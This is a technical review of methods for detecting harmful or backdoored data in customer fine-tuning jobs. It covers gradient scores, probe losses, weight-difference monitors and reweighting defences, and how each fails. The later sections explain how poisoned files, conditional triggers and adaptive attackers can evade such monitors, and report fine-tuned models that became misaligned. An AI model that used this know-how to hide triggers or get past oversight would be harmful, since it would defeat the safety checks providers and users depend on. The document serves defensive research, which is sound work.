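Springer and colleagues argue that gradients from the original model can miss danger because training steps aren't random and their direction changes as the weights move. The geometric argument that harmless fine-tuning should be safe treats the steps as random. If safety depends on 100 directions among ten million, a random step has on average only a hundred-thousandth of its squared length along them.

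For a run with very small steps, the movement after training time t is

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

Here g is the initial gradient of the customer's loss and H is the loss's Hessian. An initial gradient check measures the first term. The second term describes how the path bends, and it can point towards safety-sensitive directions even when g does not.

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's safety even when the initial gradient is zero for the weight that safety depends on. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, its safety depends only on y, and the customer's loss is a constant minus x minus xy. At the starting point, x = y = 0, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training begins by raising x alone. Once x reaches 0.1, the gradient for y is −0.1, and training raises y as well. After time t, x is about t and y is about ½t². If safety falls by 4y², the drop is about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and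 0.06 at t = 0.5.

#### The theorem and its gap

Springer and colleagues call their three requirements the Alignment Instability Condition. The first two are the earlier assumptions that safety is sharply curved along only a few directions and that the customer's initial gradient is almost perpendicular to them. The third is that the bend, Hg, has a component of at least γ along those directions, after weighting by how sharply safety is curved.

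They also assume that the original model is already optimal for the safe behaviour in question. From this they prove two results. Moving a weighted distance D along the sensitive directions costs at least ½D² in safety, minus an error that grows with the cube of the total distance moved. And under the three conditions,

D ≥ ½γt² − (a small term proportional to t) − (an error of order t³).

Substituting the second result into the first gives the t⁴ law described earlier, now as a lower bound on the loss of safety.

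The substitution has a gap. The run's total distance grows like t, so the error in the first result is of order t³. Early in training, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel all the loss the theorem is meant to guarantee.

This can happen if the safe region is also curved. If the loss of safety in the toy model is instead 4(y − ½x²)², all three conditions still hold at the starting point, but the run bends along with the safe region and loses almost no safety. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate and adds a condition that excludes this example, but the t³ error remains in that proof too. The argument shows that a reassuring first gradient doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable.

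#### What the experiments support

Springer and colleagues checked the first condition using gradients from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. They found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. Part of that pattern comes from the method, because an estimate made from 100 gradients can't show curvature in more than 100 directions.

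They did not measure the initial gradients or the bend, so the other two conditions remain untested. The score described earlier, which they call the overlap score, can be computed only from the final change in weights, so it cannot be used to predict the damage beforehand.

Their results also suggest that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably make a model more harmful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on dialogue summaries or on maths problems gave it a harmfulness score of 1.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning. These datasets may not meet the three conditions, which is why a provider would want to measure whether a dataset meets them.

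Springer and colleagues say that the curvature term still takes too much computation, but the third condition requires only the product Hg, not the whole Hessian. A provider can approximate Hg by taking a small step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the step size. This takes about one extra pass over the whole dataset. Measuring Hg for many jobs and checking which became unsafe would test the theory far better than the overlap score does.

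The theory is compatible with the successes of gradient filters. Springer and colleagues treat data that pushes the model into the sensitive directions at the very first step as a separate case, and an initial gradient check should work there. The examples that *GradShield* catches may be of this kind. Their account could also explain why insecure code looked harmless when measured with the original Mistral model, though nobody has tested that.

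### Scoring again during the run

If the relevant gradients change during training, the natural remedy is to recompute them. TracIn does this at saved checkpoints, while *GradShield* computes its scores only from the original model to save computing.

Scoring every example takes about as long as one epoch, so scoring at the start and after each of the first three epochs would double the compute for a four-epoch job. Rescoring a random 5% of the file each time would add only about 5% to the job's compute. But if 10 of 1,000 examples were harmful, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

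SimpleLoRIF's shortcuts would help only partly. A provider could still stop after the last four blocks, which cut scoring time by more than 90% in Reddy and colleagues' maths test. But it could not also use a small stand-in model that hasn't been fine-tuned, such as Qwen3-0.6B, because rescoring is meant to track changes in the model being trained.

The best time to rescore is also unclear. *GradShield*'s scores failed once the model had trained on harmful data, but in Mistral, SimpleLoRIF's signal for insecure code was much stronger after training. Reddy and colleagues measured only at the start and end of the run. Recording the AUC and the rate of misaligned answers at every checkpoint would show which rises first.

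In SimpleLoRIF's test, rescoring needs harmful answers from the model being trained. A provider that reads such answers from a checkpoint already has its warning, so the gradients can only help trace the cause. Rescoring would give an earlier warning only if it worked with harmful answers prepared in advance.

Testing the checkpoints directly may be enough for some jobs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the customer's task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate, which is an option when a customer can't access the checkpoints, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

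Those figures come from a study in which only two of 12 open models became consistently misaligned. Training on bad advice increased misalignment in all 11 models that Paulo and colleagues trained, none with more than 14 billion weights, so the safe interval may be shorter for other data. Early stopping also works only if the model can learn the task without learning the harm. If a customer's file teaches the model to answer harmful requests, learning the task makes the model dangerous, and no checkpoint will be both useful to that customer and safe.

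## Are the scores reliable enough to act on a customer's job?

Most of the experiments so far test whether a score can rank examples within one dataset. A provider with a live job has to decide whether to train on the file, change it or turn the customer away. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of a dataset, as Reddy and colleagues did, depends only on the order of the scores. A decision about a whole job also depends on how high the scores are, so a given score has to mean the same thing for a bank's file as for a hospital's.

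### How well the scores rank examples

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing SQSD, their score based on danger and safety directions, against five other scores. They used three models and two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. As in the earlier SQSD experiments, they trained a fresh model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples from each ranking. A score passed a test if the attack success rate fell at every step from the highest-ranked group to the lowest. A random ranking would pass about once in 120 tests. SQSD had 12 tests, six with each of its two danger directions, and the other scores had six each.

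In the table, the gap is the attack success rate for the highest group minus the rate for the lowest, averaged over the tests.

| Score | What it measures | Tests passed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | Push on the weights | 5 of 6 | 55.3 points |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | Push on the weights | 5 of 6 | 44.5 points |
| Reward model | Text of the request and answer | 1 of 6 | 43.8 points |
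| *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* | Activations | 0 of 6 | 33.8 points |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | Gradient similarity | 1 of 6 | 6.7 points |
| Self-Inf-N | Gradient size and answer length | 0 of 6 | 6.5 points |
| He and colleagues' activation score | Activations | 0 of 6 | 0.6 points |

SQSD's ordering was clearly the best, but its average gap over all 12 tests was 49.9 points, not far above the reward model's 43.8. The reward model is a public model that rates how unsafe an answer is from its text alone, so it is a kind of content filter. Its ratings identified the more dangerous examples in two datasets that supporters of gradient methods describe as harmless-looking.

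The reward model often failed the ordering test because the middle groups were out of order. With Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the rates from the highest-ranked group to the lowest were 59.8%, 14.9%, 4.6%, 13.8% and 5.5%. This is acceptable for a provider that only wants to delete the worst examples.

The comparison probably makes SQSD look better than it is. Wang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and they don't mention the limit to the first ten tokens when they describe He and colleagues' gradient score. Their version also subtracts similarity to two sets of refusals, each with full weight, so refusals count for more than harmful answers. This version ordered Dolly correctly for Llama-3.1-8B but roughly backwards for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues also used the results to help choose SQSD's starting checkpoint in three of its tests.

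Even SQSD's ranking depended on the benchmark. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it passed nine of the 12 tests. One group from the middle of its Alpaca ranking gave Qwen3-8B an attack success rate of 76.0% on AdvBench, higher than the top group's 70.0%. The same middle group's rate on the main benchmark was only 18.7%. A provider therefore can't assume that examples with middling scores are safe.

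### Short answers look dangerous

Gradient scores favour short answers unless researchers correct for length, because short answers tend to have higher average losses. Suppose the first token and an unexpected end marker each have a loss of 6, and every other token has a loss of 1. A five-token answer that ends sooner than the model expects averages (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 6) ÷ 5 = 3. A 50-token answer that ends where the model expects averages 55 ÷ 50 = 1.1.

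Wang and colleagues checked whether short answers are dangerous by ranking Dolly's examples by answer length alone. The group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, led to the lowest attack success rate of the five groups, 1.8%.

The compliance score of Zhang and colleagues has the opposite bias, towards long answers to open-ended questions. An unscaled gradient score could therefore make a company training a model to sort support tickets look dangerous, and the compliance score could do the same to a company training a brainstorming assistant. The second warning may be correct, since training on such examples did weaken refusals, but neither company has uploaded anything wrong.

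### How many alarms would be right

When few jobs are harmful, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 50 are harmful, and its detector flags 90% of the harmful jobs and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 45 harmful jobs and 199 harmless ones, so only about 18% of the flagged jobs are harmful.

The result depends heavily on the share of jobs that are harmful and on the false-alarm rate. If 500 of the jobs were harmful, 70% of the jobs the same monitor flagged would be harmful. If only 50 were harmful but the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the figure would be 82%. None of these studies estimates what share of real jobs is harmful. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, a provider would have to test about 3,000 harmless jobs without a single false alarm.

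The published figures are far from reliable enough to act on a customer's job. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues would flag about 28 of 50 harmful jobs and 100 of about 10,000 harmless ones.

A second monitor can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, such a monitor would still flag about 41 harmful jobs and four harmless ones out of the 244 already flagged. But two measurements from inside the same run may be wrong about the same jobs. For example, a question-and-answer format can affect both a probe loss and a gradient score. Testing the finished model's behaviour is a better second check because it measures something different.

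### From a score for each example to a score for the job

SimpleLoRIF's AUC for insecure code was only 0.604 in the misaligned Qwen model, but that measures how well the score tells one insecure example from one secure one. Averaging the scores of the many examples in a customer's file could give a much stronger signal, because their random variation partly cancels.

A simple model shows how much this could help. It is an illustration, not a result from the experiments. Assume that the scores are independent and follow normal distributions with equal variance. Compare the average score of a harmless job with that of a job of the same size, n examples, in which a fraction f is harmful. Then

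AUC for jobs = Φ(f√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for examples)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Averaging works well when the whole file is harmful and badly when somebody has hidden a few harmful examples in it. For an AUC of 0.604, Φ⁻¹ is about 0.264. With 100 examples, all of them insecure, f√n is 10 and the AUC for jobs is Φ(2.64), or about 0.996. If only ten of the 100 are insecure, f√n is 1 and the AUC is again 0.604. Mistral's score is stronger, but its AUC of 0.865 would still fall to about 0.64 for a file with ten harmful examples among 1,000.

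Averaging also makes a score less accurate if it is already worse than chance. Before training on insecure code, Mistral's AUC was 0.431, slightly worse than chance. Averaging over 100 examples would lower it to 0.04, so the harmful job would look safer than the harmless one 96% of the time.

The least realistic assumption is that harmless jobs all have the same average score. Reddy and colleagues matched their secure and insecure code closely, so subject and format hardly differed. Customers' files differ in language, length and subject, and each difference can shift every score in a file in the same direction, which averaging doesn't correct.

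If these shifts have a standard deviation half that of individual scores, the AUC for 100 insecure examples drops from 0.996 to about 0.70, and adding more examples barely improves it. Such shifts do occur. SimpleLoRIF deleted examples from Tulu 3's refusal-heavy subsets at about twice the rate for the whole dataset, so a customer whose file consisted of such data would have looked unusually dangerous.

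A provider could compare each job with harmless jobs in the same field, if it has enough of them. Or it could look for unusual examples within the file, as *GradShield* does when it sets its threshold, so that a shift affecting the whole file makes no difference. But this method can fail when the whole file is harmful, so the provider would still need to test the finished model.

### What to do about a flagged job

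Whether an alarm is reliable enough depends on what the provider does next, because milder responses need less certainty than refusing the job. If only 18% of flags are right, refusing every flagged job wrongly turns away 4.4 honest customers for each harmful job it stops. That makes sense only if releasing a harmful model would be at least 4.4 times as bad as turning away an honest customer. This might be true of a model that gives competent help with weapons, but it isn't true of one that has become slightly less likely to refuse rude jokes.

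#### Removing examples

*GradShield* shows that deleting examples need not do much harm to the customer's task performance. The researchers added 100 direct answers to harmful requests to 1,000 examples from each of four ordinary tasks: sorting news articles, maths problems and two sets of science questions. The attack success rate was 96% to 99% without a defence and at most 5% after one round of deletion. The models' task scores ranged from three points lower to four points higher than those of models trained on the whole file.

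Deletion also leaves a record. The provider can show the customer which examples it left out, and the customer can object.

#### Reducing their weight

A provider can instead keep every example but let the suspicious ones influence the model less. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, object that a method which always keeps a fixed share of the data will delete too little from a heavily poisoned file or too much from a clean one. Their method works in two stages. Before taking any jobs, the provider gives the model extra safety training designed to make the gradients of harmful examples small. During a job, it calculates a score for each example in every batch:

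r = log(probability of the customer's answer ÷ probability of a standard refusal).

Each example's weight is eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over the batch, where r is the example's score. In a batch of three examples with scores of 2, 1 and −3, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The model learns almost nothing from the third example because it is much more likely to refuse that request than to give the customer's answer.

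Antibody was tested on Llama-2-7B with GSM8K maths problems, 20% of which had been replaced with harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test requests after ordinary training and 1.2% with Antibody. Its accuracy on maths problems was also higher with Antibody, at 15.1% compared with 10.9%. On a file with no harmful examples, accuracy was 15.8% with Antibody and 12.2% without it, so an honest customer with this kind of data would lose no accuracy.

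The extra accuracy came from the first stage, though. With only the training that makes harmful gradients small, accuracy was 16.0%. Adding the weights lowered accuracy to 13.8% but cut harmful answers from 13.0% to 4.4%. Further training before the job, to refuse harmful requests, produced the final figures.

Results were worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions and the closest of the four tasks to an ordinary assistant's work. The model still gave harmful answers 24.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% after ordinary training. Judges preferred its answers to reference answers slightly less often, but the difference was only three or four questions in a test of just 105.

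The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so the model still learns from a batch in which every example is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested files with at most 25% harmful data. Answer length may also affect the weights. If the calculation uses the probability of the whole answer, as the formula suggests, a long answer can have a lower probability than a short refusal even when each of its words is easy to predict.

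The protection also weakened at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rate in *GradShield*'s main experiments. Unlike *GradShield*, it slows training on every job, harmful or not. Training took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

#### Adding safety data or hardening the model

A provider that mixes safety examples into a customer's file doesn't have to decide which of the customer's examples are harmful. But this did little against direct harmful answers in *GradShield*'s four extra tasks, where attack success rates were still 93% to 96% with 100 safety examples added.

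Nguyen and colleagues also tested Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data and limits how far the weights move. It reduced harmful answers on the poisoned maths file to 5.9%. On the clean file, however, it cut maths accuracy from 12.2% to 10.0%, so honest customers would get a less accurate model.

Another approach protects the model before any customer uploads a file. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, a separate paper from their survey, assume that a provider can't separate harmful data from harmless data. During safety training, they minimise

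loss on safe answers + λ × (harmful loss now − harmful loss after one step on harmful data).

The term in brackets measures how much the model would learn from one harmful training step, and λ controls how strongly the method penalises that learning. The resulting model should learn harmful answers slowly.

This protection weakens as jobs get larger. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, where 20% of the file was harmful, a model protected by Booster gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time after training on 500 examples, 9.1% after 1,000 and 44.5% after 2,500.

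Combining Booster with Lisa worked much better. Averaged over three tasks, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 1.8% of the time with the combination, close to Antibody's 1.3%. With Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 2.7% for the combination and 4.7% for Antibody. Neither Booster nor Lisa scores customer examples. A provider that can get this much protection without scores has less reason to accept the false alarms they produce, although Antibody usually did slightly better on the customer's task.

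#### Asking a person, or refusing the job

Human reviewers can quickly confirm an alarm about instructions for making a weapon. But when a gradient score flags a numbered list of money-saving tips, they can't tell from reading the list whether the flag is correct. They would need to see how the model behaves after training on the file.

This suggests using a training signal mainly to choose which jobs to examine more closely. Running the auditing agent eleven times on a job costs roughly $12. Auditing the 244 flagged jobs in the earlier example would cost about $2,900, compared with $120,000 for all 10,000. The five harmful jobs that the monitor missed would still get only the provider's ordinary tests.

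A provider can most easily justify refusing a customer's job when the finished model has failed a behavioural test and the provider has tried to repair it, as in *GradShield*. A high score alone is a much weaker reason to refuse.

### Customers whose data resemble harm

Some honest customers need training data that looks like an attack. A security company may train a model on vulnerable code and explanations of how attackers exploit it. A hospital may use questions about lethal doses, and a moderation company needs examples of abuse. These files could get high gradient scores for the same reasons harmful files do, and a content filter may flag them too.

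A fall in refusals might be what these customers are paying for. A security company might want the model to answer questions about exploits that the original refuses. *GradShield*'s score would count a shift from "I" to "Sure" on those questions as harm. *Antibody* would give the examples little weight, because the original model prefers a refusal. The company could pay for a model that had barely learned from the company's most important data, and not know why. The provider has to decide separately from the scores which customers may have such a model.

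The experiments give little evidence of how often this would happen. Among these researchers, only Egler and colleagues report false-alarm rates for whole jobs submitted to a commercial service. Their five harmless jobs used two sets of general conversations (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The protein and insecure-code jobs are the closest to what medical and security customers would submit, but one job of each kind is too few to show how an auditor would treat a whole industry.

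Nghiem and colleagues also measured false alarms, but on checkpoints from their own training runs, so those results don't show how often their monitor would interrupt a typical customer's job.

Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Reddy and colleagues evaluate scores for individual examples but don't measure false alarms on whole jobs. *GradShield* doesn't report how many harmless jobs fail its first safety test, though its researchers expect few to. Nguyen and colleagues use a clean maths file to show how their method affects an honest customer, but maths looks nothing like a harmful task.

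The dataset in which users request insecure code for teaching would be a good next test for gradient scores, because training on it didn't produce emergent misalignment in earlier work. If a score is as high for this dataset as for the same kind of code without the educational request, the score reflects the code and not what the training teaches. Providers could also run each monitor on several hundred past jobs from security, medical and other customers, then test the finished models to see which alarms were right.

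## Can deliberately prepared data defeat the monitor?

An honest security company may upload data that resembles an attack. An attacker instead wants a file that teaches harm but looks like ordinary work on every measurement. No monitor can rule this out, but simple arithmetic limits how well an attacker can hide such a file from a probe loss.

### The changes must add up

Suppose a provider measures the loss on a fixed probe before training and after every step, and gets L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_T. Then

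(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_T₋₁ − L_T) = L₀ − L_T,

because every loss in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Garima and colleagues built TracIn on this identity. If a run ends with the model more likely to give the probed answer, the probe loss must have fallen at some step, however the customer prepared the data.

The fall can be too small to notice at any one step. If the probe loss goes from 3.0 to 1.0 over 1,000 steps, it falls by an average of 0.002 per step. Ordinary training might move it up or down by 0.01 at each step, so an alarm that checked only single steps would miss the trend. An alarm that compared the latest loss with the starting loss would eventually measure a fall of 2.0.

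Tracing the fall in loss to particular examples is less exact. Fine-tuning services train on batches, and Garima and colleagues see no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its examples. TracIn uses each example's gradient to estimate its share, an approximation that leaves out terms of order η², where η is the learning rate.

To get past a probe loss, an attacker has to teach behaviour that the probes don't represent. A monitor that scores each example separately can also miss a large effect that builds up from many effects too small to notice.

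### Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

Probes can miss harmful behaviour even when nobody is trying to hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a standard set of questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When a system prompt told the models to write their answers as Python strings, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

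The condition can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data was recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, matched the original model's.

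Further training on good data didn't reliably remove the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then look aligned on the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled a coding task. A provider that tried to repair a model this way and checked it only with the standard questions could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

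Egler and colleagues counted a dataset of insecure code that users request for teaching as harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on such code showed significant misalignment when the test prompts included cues from the training data. A high gradient score for this dataset might therefore be correct rather than a false alarm, so the dataset is a less clear test of gradient scores than it seemed.

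In all these cases, the conditions resembled the training data. The provider has that data, so it could write probes that match the customer's file in format and subject, much as the auditing agent rewrote its benchmark. It would also need many probes, because on some individual questions misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose, even though the average across questions increased. A provider watching only one of those questions could have concluded that the worse dataset was safer.

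#### Hidden triggers in theory

A planted trigger may be much rarer than the subject of fishing. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this case as a game. An attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chances depend essentially on the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the class of possible functions is. With limited time, the defender can protect any class of functions it could learn efficiently from examples. But the paper uses a cryptographic construction to show that no efficient defence works in general for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to cover most practical computations.

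A fine-tuning customer has less control than this attacker, because the customer supplies only data and the provider does the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that the customer therefore can't use cryptography to hide a backdoor from a defender who can see the weights. Suppose the trigger depends on a secret key. If the key is part of the request, the provider can read it there. Otherwise, the key can have affected the model only through the answers in the poisoned examples. In that case the model learned the rule from examples, so the rule can't be cryptographically hard to learn.

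That is good news for providers, but it only shows what is possible in principle. It doesn't give them a practical way to find the trigger in a model with billions of weights, and a trigger can be hard to find even if it isn't cryptographically hidden.

### Effects too small to notice in one example

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, published by the UK AI Security Institute) shows that defences which look for individual harmful examples, in training or in use, are fundamentally limited. A threshold on each example's gradient score also checks individual examples, so moving from text to gradients may not avoid the problem. Checks on a whole run differ because they can add up many small effects. The finding doesn't rule out such checks, but it doesn't show that they work either.

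Most gradient scores estimate an example's effect from the slope at the original model and treat each example as independent, so they can miss the harm that prepared examples do together. Suppose a model loses d² points of safety when it moves a distance d along some sensitive direction, and each of 100 examples moves it by 0.01. The slope at the starting point is zero, so a first-order score rates every example as zero. Each example alone would reduce safety by 0.0001 points, which adds up to 0.01 over all 100. But training on all of them moves the model by 1.0 and reduces safety by a full point, 100 times that sum.

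*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for this by adding a second-order term for pairs of examples. If uᵢ is the shift in the weights associated with example i, and f is the quantity of interest, then

joint effect ≈ sum of ∇f·uᵢ + ½ × sum over all pairs of uᵢᵀHuⱼ,

where H here is the Hessian of f. A group of 100 examples has 100 first-order terms but 10,000 pairs (counting both orders, and each example with itself), so the second sum can become the larger one when the shifts point the same way. The correction can also work against a filter. If deleting each of many near-duplicates looks beneficial, the interaction term can cancel part of the benefit of deleting them all.

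It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. But *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found a strong correlation between predicted and actual group effects on real data. The paper couldn't fully explain the correlation and left open whether it would hold for neural networks. It also didn't test groups chosen to exploit the error.

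Joint effects don't break the argument about probe losses, because a measured loss already includes them.

### GradSentry: a detector with no harmful reference

However, a probe loss requires probe examples, and most of the gradient scores described so far require harmful answers, refusals or a harmful direction for comparison. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, propose a score that needs none of these. They designed it to use the shape of each example's gradient to find training examples that plant a hidden trigger.

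They take the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the final internal state into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a matrix. To save time, they keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into simple patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. The score uses the 16 largest singular values. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and

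spectral entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) ÷ log 16.

The result is 0 if a single pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With only four patterns, and log 4 in place of log 16, singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would give 0.68. Unlike many gradient scores, this one doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, which concentrates its gradient in a few patterns. A poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour and teach the link between the trigger and the attacker's output, which spreads its gradient out. To set the threshold, they fit a smooth curve to the distribution of scores in the file and look for two peaks. The threshold is the score at the lowest point between them, or 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks.

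#### What it caught

GradSentry was tested on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style. In each of the 16 combinations, 10% of the examples were poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example, and models trained on the remaining data never produced the attacker's output. Without GradSentry, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time.

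GradSentry also deleted some harmless data. On WebQA, more than two in five of the deleted examples were clean, compared with at most about one in twenty on the other three datasets. When the files contained no poisoned examples, GradSentry kept over 99% of the data in three cases but only 89.4% of WebQA, so an honest customer with a similar file would lose about a tenth of it.

It still found every poisoned example when anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data was poisoned, an advantage over methods that look for an unusual minority. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or at most about eight minutes for a file of 10,000. The choice of layer was important, because gradients for LoRA's own matrices, the obvious thing to record during a LoRA job, gave many false positives.

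#### What it may be measuring

Every attack in these experiments added the same ending to the answer, an invitation to click a malicious link. This makes the results hard to interpret, because the ending makes short answers much longer, and an answer's length can limit its spectral entropy. An output-layer gradient is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so if the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for a six-token answer has at most six non-zero singular values. Its spectral entropy can't exceed log 6 ÷ log 16, or 0.65, which is below the fallback threshold whatever the answer teaches. Many answers to factual questions are about that short.

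GradSentry may therefore have detected longer answers as well as hidden triggers. Zhao and colleagues report no control for length. A simple control would add an equally long harmless ending to some clean examples and check whether their scores rise too. Until somebody runs this test, a provider has reason to worry about false alarms on files of essays, program code or long explanations.

The method also has a narrower purpose than most of the monitors discussed earlier. The experiments don't test whether it finds bad medical advice, direct answers to harmful requests, or ordinary data that weakens refusals. The method is closer to Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for examples that a classifier learns unusually fast.

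### Which monitors have faced an informed attacker?

Computer-security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to attackers who don't adapt to the defence "necessary but not sufficient", and says tests against such attackers are of very limited use. Few of the monitors discussed here have passed a test against an attacker who does adapt.

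Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knew its score, threshold rule and layer, and who altered the poisoned examples to make their gradients look more normal. GradSentry still found all of them in eight tests. The researchers first conclude that any change that preserves the trigger also preserves its signature. They later limit their claim to the attack they tried, because their attacker influenced the score only indirectly and a stronger one could target it directly. The experiment supports this narrower claim but not the broader one.

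*GradShield* excludes hidden triggers and encoded data from its claims, but it does test whether its score works only if harmful answers begin with "Sure". When the harmful training answers began differently, the model's score for "Sure" still rose significantly. The paper also notes that anyone who submits a heavily poisoned file pays for the repeated training. The experiments on SimpleLoRIF, SQSD and weight drift used data that nobody had designed to fool those scores.

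Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditing agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Two studies from November 2026 look for hidden triggers in the weights of the finished model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights and flagged 85% of the updates that contained a particular trigger. A smaller open model given the same task flagged none of the poisoned updates. The researchers had designed the summary around that kind of trigger, and they didn't test an attacker who knew about the summary or the model reading it.

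*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also finds a trace of the trigger, and its researchers know of no published attack designed to minimise that kind of trace. But after they restored every weight they had scanned to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The trace accompanies the harmful behaviour but doesn't produce it, so the two may not always occur together.

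A detector for harmful requests to deployed models shows how badly an untested defence can fail. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports a test of this detector against an existing attack. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful tasks with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of the attempts. The attack was designed to overcome the model's refusals, not to evade the detector. The paper attributes the failure to the detector's single fixed rule, which an attacker can always respond to once the defender has committed to it.

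Fine-tuning customers have a harder task than that attacker, who could see inside the model. But some scores transfer between models, so keeping the weights closed does not protect the monitor completely.

### Making evasion harder

A provider can keep its probes private and change them from job to job. An attacker who doesn't know the probes has to hide the behaviour from every probe the provider might use. This helps most when the behaviour is fairly common. If 1% of plausible requests trigger it, 300 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that reveals it. If one in a million triggers it, the chance is 0.03%.

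Changing the monitor also limits what an attacker can learn from repeated attempts, much as updating an activation probe made it harder for models to learn to fool it. But keeping the monitor secret makes it harder for honest customers to fix rejected files, because an attacker could use the same explanations to learn about the monitor. A provider also should not rely on secrecy when evaluating the monitor. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes testing defences with attacks adapted to them, to avoid "security through obscurity".

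#### Measuring the whole run

Statistics for a whole run don't depend on any single example looking suspicious. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first few words of random web pages before and after fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. A language-model agent given this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

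One case is relevant to the auditing agent's worst failure, the job built from number sequences. Researchers examined a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, and the difference in activations pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This was a single model with a harmless trait, but the measurement inside it revealed a lesson that a reader would not find in the data. The traces mostly disappear when the training data also includes unrelated text, so a provider couldn't treat the absence of a trace as reassuring. Nor could it treat a mixed file as suspicious, since many legitimate files are mixed too.

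In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor a deployed model using the change in its weights. They apply singular value decomposition to the change in two matrices per layer and keep the 20 strongest directions from each, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They record how closely the activations on normal requests align with each direction, then flag any request whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

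If n requests are all ordinary, the newest has at most about a 1/n chance of being the highest on a given direction and the same chance of being the lowest, so the chance of a false alarm across t directions is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, about 256,000 ordinary requests would guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1%, though the measured rates in the trigger experiments were already below that.

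In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to requests containing a hidden trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to the trigger words being common in the traffic they used to define "normal". A provider should therefore define the normal range with traffic that the customer doesn't control. The method detects a trigger only when someone uses it, so it can block an attack in progress but can't certify a model before release.

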